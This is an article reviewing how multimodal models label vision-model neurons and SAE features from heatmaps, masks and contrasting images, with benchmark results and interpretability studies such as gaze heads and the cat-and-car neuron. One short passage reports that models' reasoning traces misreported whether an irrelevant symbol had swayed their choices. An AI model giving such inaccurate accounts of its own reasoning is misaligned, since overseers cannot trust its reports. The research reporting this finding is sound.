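A label can be incomplete if the marking hides what surrounds the active region. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass only near animals, a real counterpart to the synthetic neuron for grass near a dog in the tests of MAIA. A mask or a tight crop hides the animals, while a heatmap keeps them visible. But an explainer with contextual bias would probably mention nearby animals for an ordinary grass neuron too, so its mention of them is weak evidence that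 a neuron depends on them.

Neurons that respond to position cause a similar problem. Hernandez and colleagues also found neurons for the area on top of a line. A crop of that area might show only plain sky or wall. A mask would show where the area is in the frame, but it would hide the line if the neuron isn't active on the line.

It can be hard to tell whether the surroundings improved or spoiled a label. Bai and colleagues show an early-layer neuron in ResNet-50 whose crops suggest only "blue", while the whole photographs suggest "aquatic", which they treat as the better description. But early layers tend to respond to simple properties, and Hernandez and colleagues found that neurons described with many adjectives were most common there. So "blue" may well be right, and "aquatic" may be the same kind of mistake as the bird on the branch. Photographs of blue cars would help to decide because,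 unlike crops or whole pictures of the sea, they show blue without water.

The surroundings are more clearly useful in another of their examples. The crops for a neuron in a later layer were so small that they were likely to mislead the captioning model, but two whole photographs in the same set made it much clearer that the shared concept was "canine".

Heatmaps distort colour in the very region the explainer has to describe. A green overlay makes a brown branch look greenish, and an explainer told to ignore the green has to guess the original colour. Gu and colleagues avoid this by also providing the plain photograph. That restores the colours but doesn't ensure that the explainer follows the marking, as GPT-4o's mistake with the ring showed. Pairing the plain photograph with a masked copy corrected that mistake and may be the best compromise, because it preserves the context and still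 shows clearly which part to describe. So far, the evidence for this is one group's informal comparison with GPT-4o.

It is unclear whether newer models still need this help. In their main comparison, Gu and colleagues always gave GPT-5.6-Terra the top images with overlays, so the results don't show how it would have done with masks or crops.

In that comparison, adding photographs with low activation to the marked top images, much as FALCON had done, raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset and subject model. The gains were smallest on ImageNet's everyday photographs and largest on birds. GPT-5.6-Terra was comparing pictures, not writing labels, so the benefit for labels could be smaller.

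## Whether multimodal models can follow marks drawn on an image

GPT-4o's description of the ring instead of the marked wood may reflect a general weakness in following marks. Such mistakes are hard to count in pictures of neuron activations, because nobody knows the right label for most neurons. They are easier to count with ordinary objects, since a researcher can, for example, draw a box around the dog in a photograph of a dog on a sofa and check whether the model says "dog".

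No published test seems to check whether models can follow neuron heatmaps, using regions whose contents the researchers already know. Rott Shaham and colleagues' 85 synthetic neurons could be used for such a test because they come with outlines and true descriptions, but the team used them to compare whole labelling systems. The closest tests use boxes, outlines and patches of colour, and most of these haven't been run on the newest models.

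### What the newest models can locate

The strongest models of late 2026 have mostly taken the reverse test, finding a region from a description. In *GroundAnything* (2026), GPT-6 Astra picked the right element in 93.2% of the screenshots in the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark. *MarrBench* (2026) tests models as agents on classic vision problems, such as outlining objects. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2. On one tissue image, all three traced all 11 glands, with an overlap of 0.81 to 0.83.

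Models did much worse on other tests. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 located 32.4% of the screen elements, while people, tested under somewhat different conditions, located 96.9%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while people averaged 96.1%.

A model's success at finding a described region is only indirect evidence that it can interpret heatmaps. If a picture shows a bird on a branch and the prompt asks for the branch, the bird is unlikely to interfere, because the prompt names the target. With a heatmap over the branch, the model has to name what is highlighted, and it could name the bird by mistake.

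### Naming what is inside a mark

For *Grasp Any Region*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 424 questions about marked regions. Nearly half concern the colour, shape, texture or material of one object. The rest are about positions, relations between marked objects, and whether a marked object is real or something like a reflection. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.2% correctly, o3 61.3%, GPT-4o 53.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 52.8% and InternVL3-78B 50.5%. Some of the errors are unrelated to the marks, since a model can find the right object and still mistake its material.

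For *VP-Bench*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew eight kinds of mark on photographs and asked 28 models multiple-choice questions about whether a mark was present, how many there were, where they were and what they referred to. The kind of mark closest to a heatmap fills the object's area with colour.

| | Naming the marked object, all marks | All questions, boxes | All questions, coloured fills |
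|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 80.5% | 93.6% | 71.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 79.7% | 94.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.8% | 92.9% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 74.8% | 93.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Average of all models | 70.2% | 87.5% | 69.9% |

InternVL3-14B is one of the two explainers that often gave animal labels to background features in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment. Here it named the marked object about three times in four, roughly ten percentage points below people. So it can follow marks, at least when it has a few answers to choose from. But the photographs and annotations come from COCO, which was built around objects such as dogs and chairs, so a model that always describes the main objects would often be right without following the marks. The test would need marks on lawns, walls and branches to measure the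 error that matters most for labelling.

Models also need to be told what a coloured fill means. Xu and colleagues normally added a short description of the mark to the question. Without it, InternVL3-78B's score on coloured fills fell from 80.0% to 50.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 68.7% to 41.4%. Their scores on boxes hardly changed. A patch of colour is easier than a box to mistake for part of the scene. Prompts for labelling neurons usually explain the heatmap, but explanations didn't stop GPT-4o from describing the ring.

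Both tests suggest that the weakness was smaller in better models but remained in 2025. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the older GPT-4o by almost 11 points. In Xu and colleagues' test, the smallest InternVL3 model named 63.5% of marked objects correctly, and the largest named 79.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 seem to have no published scores on either test. GPT-5.6-Terra did well with Gu and colleagues' heatmaps, but Gu and colleagues had also left out most background features.

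### How the look of a mark changes the answer

Details that people would ignore can affect how well a model uses a mark. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on photographs with small labelled markers. The models had to say which of two marked points was closer to the camera, or which point in a second image matched a marked point in the first. Accuracy on the same questions changed by up to 21 percentage points across 16 marker styles.

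In one depth test, replacing circles with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 76.5% to 63.5%. Larger label text raised it to 77.7%, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro. No marker style was best for every model. Even JPEG compression too slight for people to notice changed the ranking of the models, though it had almost no effect on their ranking in an ordinary benchmark.

These markers were small, so the size of the effect may differ for heatmaps. But Ferrando and colleagues used a single green overlay, and a different colour or a more transparent overlay might have changed their counts of animal labels. A researcher could check this by labelling just a few hundred features under several styles.

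Marking an image sometimes makes a model's answer worse than leaving it unmarked. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures in which one object stands out from many similar ones, and asked how it differs. Some pictures were photographs, and others were artificial grids in which one shape had a different colour, size or orientation. The models got either no hint, the object's coordinates in the text, or a red box around the object. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

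| Model and pictures | No hint | Coordinates | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, photographs | 47.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet, photographs | 48.2 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, photographs | 41.6 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o, grids | 89.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet, grids | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, grids | 88.8 | 93.6 | 74.7 |

The scores on photographs are strikingly low, given that people notice the odd object in such pictures without any help. The red box raised Claude Sonnet's score on photographs but lowered GPT-4o's by 5 points there and by almost 16 on grids. Coordinates for the same object caused no such drop, so the drawing itself must have caused most of the loss. The models may have counted the red box as part of what made the object different. Five worked examples brought GPT-4o back to 87.4 on grids, but its score on photographs fell further, to 38.4.

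*A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a symbol can influence newer models even when it is unrelated to the task. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a short program that could use either recursion (a function that calls itself) or a loop. Without a picture, Claude and GPT-5.4 always chose the loop. When given a picture of a red heart and told to look at it, both always chose recursion. A yellow tick raised Gemini's share of recursive programs from 40% to 90%. Describing the symbols in words had little effect.

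The models' accounts of their own reasoning were a poor guide to whether a symbol had influenced them. When a symbol had changed Gemini's behaviour, 71.5% of its reasoning traces described the symbol as irrelevant. When a symbol had no effect on GPT-5.4, 74.7% of its traces described the symbol as having mattered. So asking an explainer whether it used the heatmap, or whether it ignored the green, is unlikely to produce a reliable answer.

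These symbols were separate pictures in a programming task, and random noise and ordinary photographs had almost no effect. That isn't enough to conclude that a green overlay pushes labels towards any particular subject, but a researcher can't assume that a model uses a mark only as a pointer. Giving the explainer the same photographs with the heatmap moved to a random place would show how much of the label depends on where the colour is.

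### The attention heads that choose what to describe

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, found a small part of Qwen3-VL-8B that largely controls which region the model describes. The model's language part has 1,152 attention heads. The researchers joined six comic panels into a strip, asked about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention every head paid to every panel just before the answer. A head's score is

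gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where A₁₁ is the attention the head pays to panel 1 when the question is about panel 1, and so on. A high score requires a head to look at the picture a lot and to move its attention with the question. The researchers called the 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7% of the total, gaze heads. When the model is asked to describe all the panels in order, their attention moves from panel to panel along with the text.

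To test whether these heads determine the description, Gandikota and Bau blocked the heads' attention to every panel except one, left the other heads alone, and asked the model what was happening in the strip. On 500 new strips, the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Restricting randomly chosen heads instead gave 14.6%, and restricting all the heads produced nonsense. The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When they directed the gaze heads to an object, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they used other heads. For small objects, the figure was 61.7%.

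An explainer could detect the green patches and still describe the bird if its gaze heads attend to the bird. Researchers could check this by recording where the gaze heads attend while the model labels a background feature. They could also leave the image unmarked and direct the gaze heads to the patches where the feature is active. This would preserve the photograph's colours and let the other heads use the surroundings. Nobody seems to have tried either method on neuron labels, and features that are active on only a few patches would probably be the hardest.

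A follow-up paper, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), explains how the gaze heads get their target. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into another with a different strip and question, then checked which letter the model answered with.

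Sixteen "binding heads" first compare the words of the question with the picture and produce a pointer to the matching panel. In 85.9% of cases, copying their output into the other run changed the answer to the letter in the panel they pointed to, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Another group of heads carries the pointer to the place where the answer begins, and the gaze heads follow it to the panel and read the letter. The same binding heads work when the question identifies a panel by colour.

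If the model handles heatmaps in the same way, it has to match words such as "highlighted in green" to the green patches before the gaze heads can attend to them. That would help explain why describing a coloured fill in words improved Xu and colleagues' scores so much. The matching could also fail on some heatmaps, because a faint green tint over leaves is harder to match than a panel with a clear colour. Gandikota and colleagues didn't test overlays, so this is a guess.

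Not every model has effective gaze heads. Gandikota and Bau could redirect InternVL3.5-8B 62.7% of the time, but LLaVA-1.5-13B only 39.0% and Bunny-3B 8.3%. They suspect that gaze heads develop when the vision encoder and the language model train together, since the encoders in the LLaVA models and Bunny were frozen. Gemma 3's encoder was frozen too, so it may lack effective gaze heads, but Gandikota and Bau didn't test it. Ferrando and colleagues' results showed no sign of such a difference between Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which gave animal labels to background features about equally often.

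### Possible causes of misreading

Attention to prominent objects is the most plausible cause of labels that name the bird, because the gaze-head experiments show that moving a model's attention is enough to change what it describes. *VAUQ* (2026) reports a related failure in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose attention missed relevant information in a picture with several dominant objects. That is a single example from an old model, and direct measurements on heatmaps are still missing.

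Training is probably part of the reason models ignore or misread marks. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) argues that learning to write captions teaches models to attend to the whole image instead of specific regions. *Visual Prompting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes the problem to a shortage of varied marked images in the training data. In support of this, small models trained on regions can beat much larger general ones. Wang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model scored 67.9 on a test of describing a given region, while GPT-4o scored 61.5 and o1 scored 62.5.

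Heatmaps also require a model to read colour intensity as a quantity, as some charts do. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, found that ChartGemma, a three-billion-parameter model trained on charts, answered chart questions about as well as GPT-4o and Gemini. This suggests that training on a type of picture can make up for a model's smaller size, though the questions covered many kinds of chart and didn't test colour scales separately.

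But training on drawn marks has had mixed results. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) trained LLaVA models on images with many kinds of marks. On Xu and colleagues' test, the 7B version averaged 72.6%, compared with 64.0% for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5. On questions about which object was marked, however, the 7B version scored 53.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.3%, and the 13B version did worse than its ordinary counterpart. The 7B version's gain came from questions about how many marks there were and where they were, and it became worse at telling whether a mark was present.

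A more promising approach is to reward a model for descriptions that would let someone find the region again. In *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026), the model describes a region and then reconstructs it from its own description. If the marked region was the branch but the model wrote "a bird", the description would lead back to the bird and earn little reward. The trained model answered 65.1% of questions about regions correctly, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. It got slightly worse at questions about position, because colours and shapes are more useful than positions for reconstruction.

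Models could also have learned in training to report what usually appears in such a scene. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested this on pictures that defy common sense. The quality of the visual evidence clearly affected the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Prior expectations had a small effect, distinguishable from zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol in some versions of the analysis. So the newest models probably don't mention birds merely because birds are common on branches.

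Tinting a region can make a model describe that region wrongly. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 65.3% of the questions about shape correctly but only 34.8% of those about colour. Colour questions weren't harder for every model, since Wang and colleagues' own 8B model, which receives the region separately from the photograph, did slightly better on colour than on shape. A coloured mark could explain GPT-4o's gap, but each category has fewer than 70 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was much smaller. Tint also wouldn't explain why the model described a bird.

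Low resolution explains errors on small regions better than errors on large ones. Redirecting gaze heads worked less well on small objects, and Feng and colleagues' results with JPEG compression show that models can depend on fine details of a marked image. But lawns, water and wooden tables usually cover large areas, and GPT-4o's description of the ring can't be due to a mark too small to see.

The explainer may also lose track when it gets many pictures at once. VLM2-Bench tests whether models can match things across images, and its project page from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) reports that models were much worse at linking ordinary objects than people, whom they could keep track of by name. Liao and colleagues' explainer also did better with one image at a time. Showing several images at once is therefore a likely cause of vague or missing labels. The foreground error can happen with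 a single image, though, since GPT-4o chose the ring over the wood when given only one photograph.

### Overlays that help

Overlays can also improve a model's answers. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used a second model, such as CLIP, to find the parts of a picture relevant to a question, then multiplied the picture's pixels by the resulting heatmap. This raised LLaVA-1.5's scores by 3.8% and 2.9% on two general benchmarks.

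The overlay was easier to follow than a neuron's heatmap because it emphasised the things the question was already about, so the words and the mark pointed to the same place. The multiplication also darkens areas with low heatmap values, which makes the overlay more like a soft mask than a green tint. Gemma 3 and InternVL3 made far fewer foreground errors when the marking was a mask.

Removing a mark can worsen a model's performance when the model has learned to rely on it. *Cross-modal Context-aware Learning for Visual Prompt Guided Multimodal Image Understanding* (2025) describes a model for aerial and satellite images that takes a box as part of its input. Without the box, its captions became generic descriptions of the scene, and its scores dropped much more than when the researchers changed the size of the language model.

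In newer work, models draw the marks themselves. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trains a model to locate the relevant region before it answers. In a test on high-resolution images, the trained model's region contained the target for 91.1% of the questions, compared with 88.0% for the base model's. This doesn't show that the model would read a heatmap correctly, because it chose the region itself and didn't have to interpret someone else's mark.

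The best overlay probably depends on the explainer. *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (2024) optimised a mark to draw the attention of each of five vision encoders, and each encoder needed a different pattern. A heatmap style that works for Gemma 3 may therefore need retesting with GPT-6.2 Astra.

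## Whether the marked region is what drives the neuron

An explainer that follows every mark can still mislabel a neuron if something outside the marked region activates it, or if the top images suggest the wrong property.

### How one patch can activate a unit at another

Vision transformers move information between patches through attention. At each layer, an attention head computes an update for patch p from the contents of all the patches:

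update for p = Σ (attention from p to q × content of q)

The sum runs over every patch q, and the attention weights add up to 1. The layer then adds this update to patch p's existing representation.

Suppose that in the bird photograph, the stronger branch patch gives half its attention to itself and half to the bird patch above it, and that the branch's content pushes the feature up by 4 and the bird's by 8. Ignoring what the patch held before, the activation is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. The activation map shows a 6 on the branch, although two-thirds of it comes from the bird. A mask would hide the bird, so a perfect reader would answer "a branch".

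Real models repeat this mixing at every layer. Lim and colleagues trained their SAE on the output of layer 11 of 12 in CLIP's image encoder, after eleven rounds of attention. They still treat the activation map as a "soft segmentation mask" that shows which patches contribute to a concept. Their examples look reasonable. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the hen both times, while others were active on yellow areas and a net. But the researchers chose these features because they were interpretable, and a map can highlight the hen even if the feature also depends on the farmyard around it.

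Some patches hold very little information about their own part of the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large vision transformers use about 2% of patches to store information about the whole image. These patches mostly lie in plain areas such as sky or wall, where the model loses little by overwriting the local content. A simple classifier was better at identifying the main object from one of these patches than from an ordinary patch, but worse at locating the patch in the image. If a feature fires on such a patch in the sky, the heatmap would colour the sky, and an explainer that read it correctly would answer "sky", even though the feature may be responding to information about the whole image.

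Darcet and colleagues eliminated the odd patches by training the model with a few extra positions, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The model then stores its global information in the registers instead. Newer encoders such as DINOv3 have registers, but the original CLIP does not. Registers don't stop ordinary attention between patches, so they remove only the most extreme cases.

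Features of the CLS token have no activation map, so they avoid the risk of a misleading one. But any heatmap for such a feature depends on the method used to trace its value back to the patches, and different methods can highlight different regions.

### Hiding the region and measuring again

The direct test is to change the marked region and run the subject model again. In the example above, if the attention weights stayed the same, replacing the bird with sky would lower the activation from 6 to 2, while replacing the branch would lower it only to 4. The unmarked bird therefore matters more than the marked branch. Researchers can also keep only the marked region. If the activation stays at 6, the region is enough on its own.

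Hiding the marked region and keeping only that region are both useful tests because a neuron may need two things together, like the synthetic neuron for grass near a dog. Hiding only the grass would make this neuron look like an ordinary grass neuron, while keeping only the grass would show that grass alone is not enough to activate it.

The result also depends on what replaces the marked region. A black square adds sharp edges that may activate or suppress the neuron, and it makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data. Sky or grass from another photograph looks more natural but adds new content. A careful test would use several replacements and compare the drop in activation with the drop from hiding other regions of the same size.

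Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) come closest to this test for SAE features in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They studied features of CLIP's vision transformer with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen activation. The resulting maps often differed from the ordinary activation maps. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. When they inserted patches into an image in order of importance, patches that ranked high on the attribution maps restored the feature's activation more effectively than the patches where the feature was most active.

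This is good evidence that activation maps can mislead in a real vision transformer. It doesn't show how often labels are wrong, because an explainer that sees the whole photograph may still give the right label if the missing part is next to the marked part and belongs to the same object. It also doesn't show how often the maps mislead in Gemma 3 or InternVL3, the models in the main comparison of masks and heatmaps.

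Bai and colleagues' check on their crops and MAIA's edits cover part of this test, but pipelines that generate a label directly from masks or heatmaps usually omit it.

### Finding the concept by contrast

Another option is to leave the images unmarked and also show the explainer what the unit does not respond to. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Microsoft Research in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They used only CLS tokens, so they had no activation maps to draw. The explainer saw images that activated a feature and images that did not, and had to name the visual concept found only in the first group.

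They worked with three collections:

- **SynthFace** contains computer-generated faces, with exact records of each face's glasses, hair, lighting and so on.
- **Hancock** contains microscope images of tissue from patients with head and neck cancer.
- **BigEarthNet** contains satellite images from ten European countries.

The study interpreted DINOv3 on faces and satellite images, and UNI2, a model built for microscope slides, on tissue. Their SAEs were small, with 512 features for DINOv3 and 768 for UNI2. GPT-4.1 was the main explainer, and the team repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4.1 also judged all the labels, using a detection test with up to 100 activating and 100 inactive images per feature. Guessing scores about 50% on this test. On faces, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant.

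More examples helped on every collection. With one image of each kind, GPT-4.1's labels for faces had an average F1 of 48.2%, no better than guessing. The score rose to 57.0% with four, 59.3% with eight and 60.9% with 24. On tissue it rose from 64.3% to 68.1%, and on satellite images from 63.4% to 69.7%. Two faces differ in age, hair, clothes, lighting and background, so the explainer can't easily tell from a single pair which difference matters. Most of the gain on faces came from the first eight images, which suggests that the usual five top images are somewhat too few, at least without marking.

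The best way to arrange the images depended on the collection. For faces, putting the activating images in one grid and the inactive ones in another scored 59.9%, compared with 56.1% for sending every image separately. For tissue and satellite images, sending them separately scored 1.7 points higher. Meissen and colleagues think grids suit faces because the faces line up, which makes them easy to compare. However, only the prompt for separate images asked for the "most noticeable change", which could encourage an explainer to overlook small features.

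This kind of contrast can overcome the explainer's preference for the main subject. Every SynthFace picture in both groups has a face in the foreground, so the face can't be the difference between them. GPT-4.1's best labels included "Natural Mountainous Outdoor Setting", with an F1 of 92%, and "Forest Environment Background", with 88%, both produced without any heatmap or mask. These are selected successes, and a background is easier to notice when the explainer is explicitly asked for a difference. But they show that an explainer can label background features from whole pictures if the comparison rules out the foreground.

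For the branch feature, random inactive photographs from a general collection would rarely include a bird, so the comparison would leave "a bird on a branch" as plausible as before. SynthFace avoids this problem because its makers could vary the face and the background separately.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Meissen and colleagues compared the usual practice of using only the most activating images with random sampling from wider ranges of activation. In the table, "top 10%" means a random sample from the top tenth, by activation, of the images that activate the feature. The scores are F1 percentages with GPT-4.1 as the explainer.

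| Activating images shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On the synthetic faces, strong examples worked well. On the two real collections, using only the most extreme images lowered performance by about six points compared with the best range. A method from earlier work, which chooses the most similar of the extreme images, did no better.

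One explanation is that the strongest examples in real data are often oddities. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for hypochromasia (unusually pale staining of tissue). It may fire most strongly on empty slides, which have no tissue to stain. An explainer shown only those slides would reasonably answer "blank slide". Marking the active region wouldn't help, since the whole slide would be active. The other explanation is that extreme examples are too similar, so they share many properties besides the one that drives the activation.

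Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its effect on the rest of the network. The inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different from the ones that activate it most, and cannot be reliably predicted from them. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to branches and less strongly to wire fences. A label based on the top five images would cover only the branches, even if fences are much more common and matter more to the model's behaviour overall.

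The best activation range was in the middle for tissue and satellite images and near the top for faces, so weak activations aren't a better guide. Sampling from several activation levels would at least let the explainer check whether the same description still fits as the activation falls.

### Generated pairs that differ in one property

Random inactive images can differ from the activating ones in many ways. Meissen and colleagues therefore tried to make pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They start with the subject model's representation z of a real image and move it along the concept's direction v until the activation reaches a chosen target:

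z* = z + v × (target activation − current activation) / ‖v‖²

When the activation is measured along v, dividing by ‖v‖², the squared length of v, makes the new activation exactly equal the target, however long v is. One version of z gets a high target and the other a low one. A diffusion model, which generates images from the representation, turns each version into a picture. Ideally, the pictures show the same person with and without glasses. Researchers call such pairs counterfactual because one picture shows what the other would have looked like with a single change.

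The team compared these pairs with other sources of inactive images. The scores are again F1 percentages.

| Inactive images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest real image, by SAE features | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest real image, by representation | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
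| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random inactive images take no extra work to obtain, and they improved the labels in every column, although the gain on tissue was not statistically significant. Qwen3-VL gained the most, at 14 points. Without inactive images for comparison, a weaker explainer may have described only the features that faces generally share.

Generated pairs did best only for faces with GPT-4.1, where they beat random images by 1.3 points. With Qwen3-VL they did worse than random images. On tissue and satellite images they did worse than showing no inactive images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the concepts. Glasses and hats are separate objects, so a generator can remove them without changing the face. But it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water, and the generator has to replace most of the scene.

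The pairs may also differ in more than the concept. When the generator rebuilt images without any change, the subject model's representations of the originals and the copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images, where 1 is a perfect match. So even a face that should stay the same changes noticeably. These changes can't easily explain why the pairs helped on faces and hurt on satellite images, since the satellite copies were closer to their originals. The paper doesn't report whether the unit's activation in the finished pictures matched the target. Without that measurement, a generated pair shows what the generator associates with the direction v, which may not be what drives the unit.

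Another drawback is the computing time needed to train the image generators. The generators for faces and satellite images each took about three and a half days to train on four A100 graphics processors. Meissen and colleagues suggest that general image generators might replace these specialised ones.

The poor results for the nearest real images are surprising, because Bouanani and colleagues improved their labels with similar images that had below-average activation. How the images were selected may explain the difference. Meissen and colleagues searched for the real image closest to the altered representation z*, and as they describe it, the search covered all images, including ones that activate the feature. Some of their "inactive" images may therefore have contained the concept. They attribute the poor results to the rarity of real images that differ in only one respect.

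### Labels for known concepts and for SAE features

To check the whole procedure, Meissen and colleagues used 14 attributes that SynthFace records, such as glasses, beards and closed eyes. They trained a simple classifier on DINOv3's representations to find a direction for each attribute, then had GPT-4.1 label the directions without being told the attributes. The labels scored 85.2% with random inactive images and 87.5% with generated pairs. The true names scored 88.2% rather than 100% because the classifiers make mistakes.

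Most of the labels from random images were right or nearly right, such as "Wearing Glasses" for eyeglasses, but two were clearly off. The direction for red lipstick was labeled "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for dark hair was labeled "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The hair label makes sense as a contrast, since a hat hides the hair, but it leads to the wrong prediction for anyone with uncovered blonde hair. A set of labels can therefore average only three points below the true names even if some of them describe the wrong property.

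GPT-4.1's labels did much worse on ordinary SAE features, averaging only 67.2% even with generated pairs. Of the 512 features, 116 scored above 75% with both random images and generated pairs, 60 only with random images, 54 only with generated pairs, and 281, more than half, with neither. The same explainer and judge handled the known attributes well, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the features. Some may have no simple meaning, and others may be too subtle for GPT-4.1 to detect. The paper's conclusion that automatic labelling is "broadly feasible" therefore seems too strong for faces.

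In one of the failures, GPT-4.1 gave a feature a plausible label that was apparently too narrow, "Old Wooden Interior Background". The label had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. The usual formula gives an F1 of 0.64, so the paper apparently averages each measure over activating and inactive images. The three figures are consistent with a judge finding about a tenth of the activating images and wrongly marking none of the inactive ones. If so, old wooden rooms do activate the feature, but most of the images that activate it show something else.

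Contrast between images can't fully separate a cause from its usual companion either. Meissen and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let φ be the F1 that a unit's correct label would get, and let c measure how often the correct concept and a wrong one occur together. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong label then gets

F1 ≈ c × φ

If the correct label "branch" would score 0.95 and branches and birds appear together 80% of the time, "bird" scores about 0.76. A researcher who sees only the 0.76 can't tell whether the label is wrong or the label is right and the neuron is noisy. Adding photographs that show only one of the two would lower the co-occurrence rate and expose the mistake.

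### The "cat and car" neuron

Sometimes the marked region is the right one and the explainer names the objects in it correctly, but the neuron responds to a property those objects share. The Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, for years the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, may be such a case.

*what are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument for that reading. If the neuron responded to something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, then other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the post, researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron. But such a test rules out only the shared properties that someone has thought of. Testing snakes and ferrets can rule out sleekness, but it provides little evidence about shape.

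In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this neuron and similar evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for polysemantic neurons at OpenAI. Gao (2026) gives the most detailed description of the new account in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. In this account, the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, as do the fronts of cars, while round things such as balls and wheels reduce its activation. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports the V-shape explanation.

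Gao attributes part of the earlier mistake to the pictures. Researchers used to generate an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. Inception v1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the generated images tended to include whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron's activation depended on them. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Its suppression by round objects was informative because a detector of cats and cars would have no particular reason to be suppressed by them.

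If this account is right, "cat faces and the fronts of cars" is a poor label even though it accurately describes many top images, because it would lead a researcher to expect no response to a flame. A heatmap could not reveal the problem, since the colour would lie on the cat's face and the car's bonnet, where the V is. An SAE that split the neuron into a cat feature and a car feature would produce two labels and hide the V shape that cats and cars share.

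In a similar case from the same network, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing one concept among unrelated ones. Gao reports a newer explanation, that those neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. Dogs in photographs often do, which would explain why the pictures that activated the neurons most were full of dogs.

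The images that activate a neuron may not all share one property. Cammarata thinks neurons often grow by adding related cases, and calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last cases have little in common. An explainer that has to name one element present in every image would struggle with a vision neuron like this, and might choose something incidental because all the images contain it.

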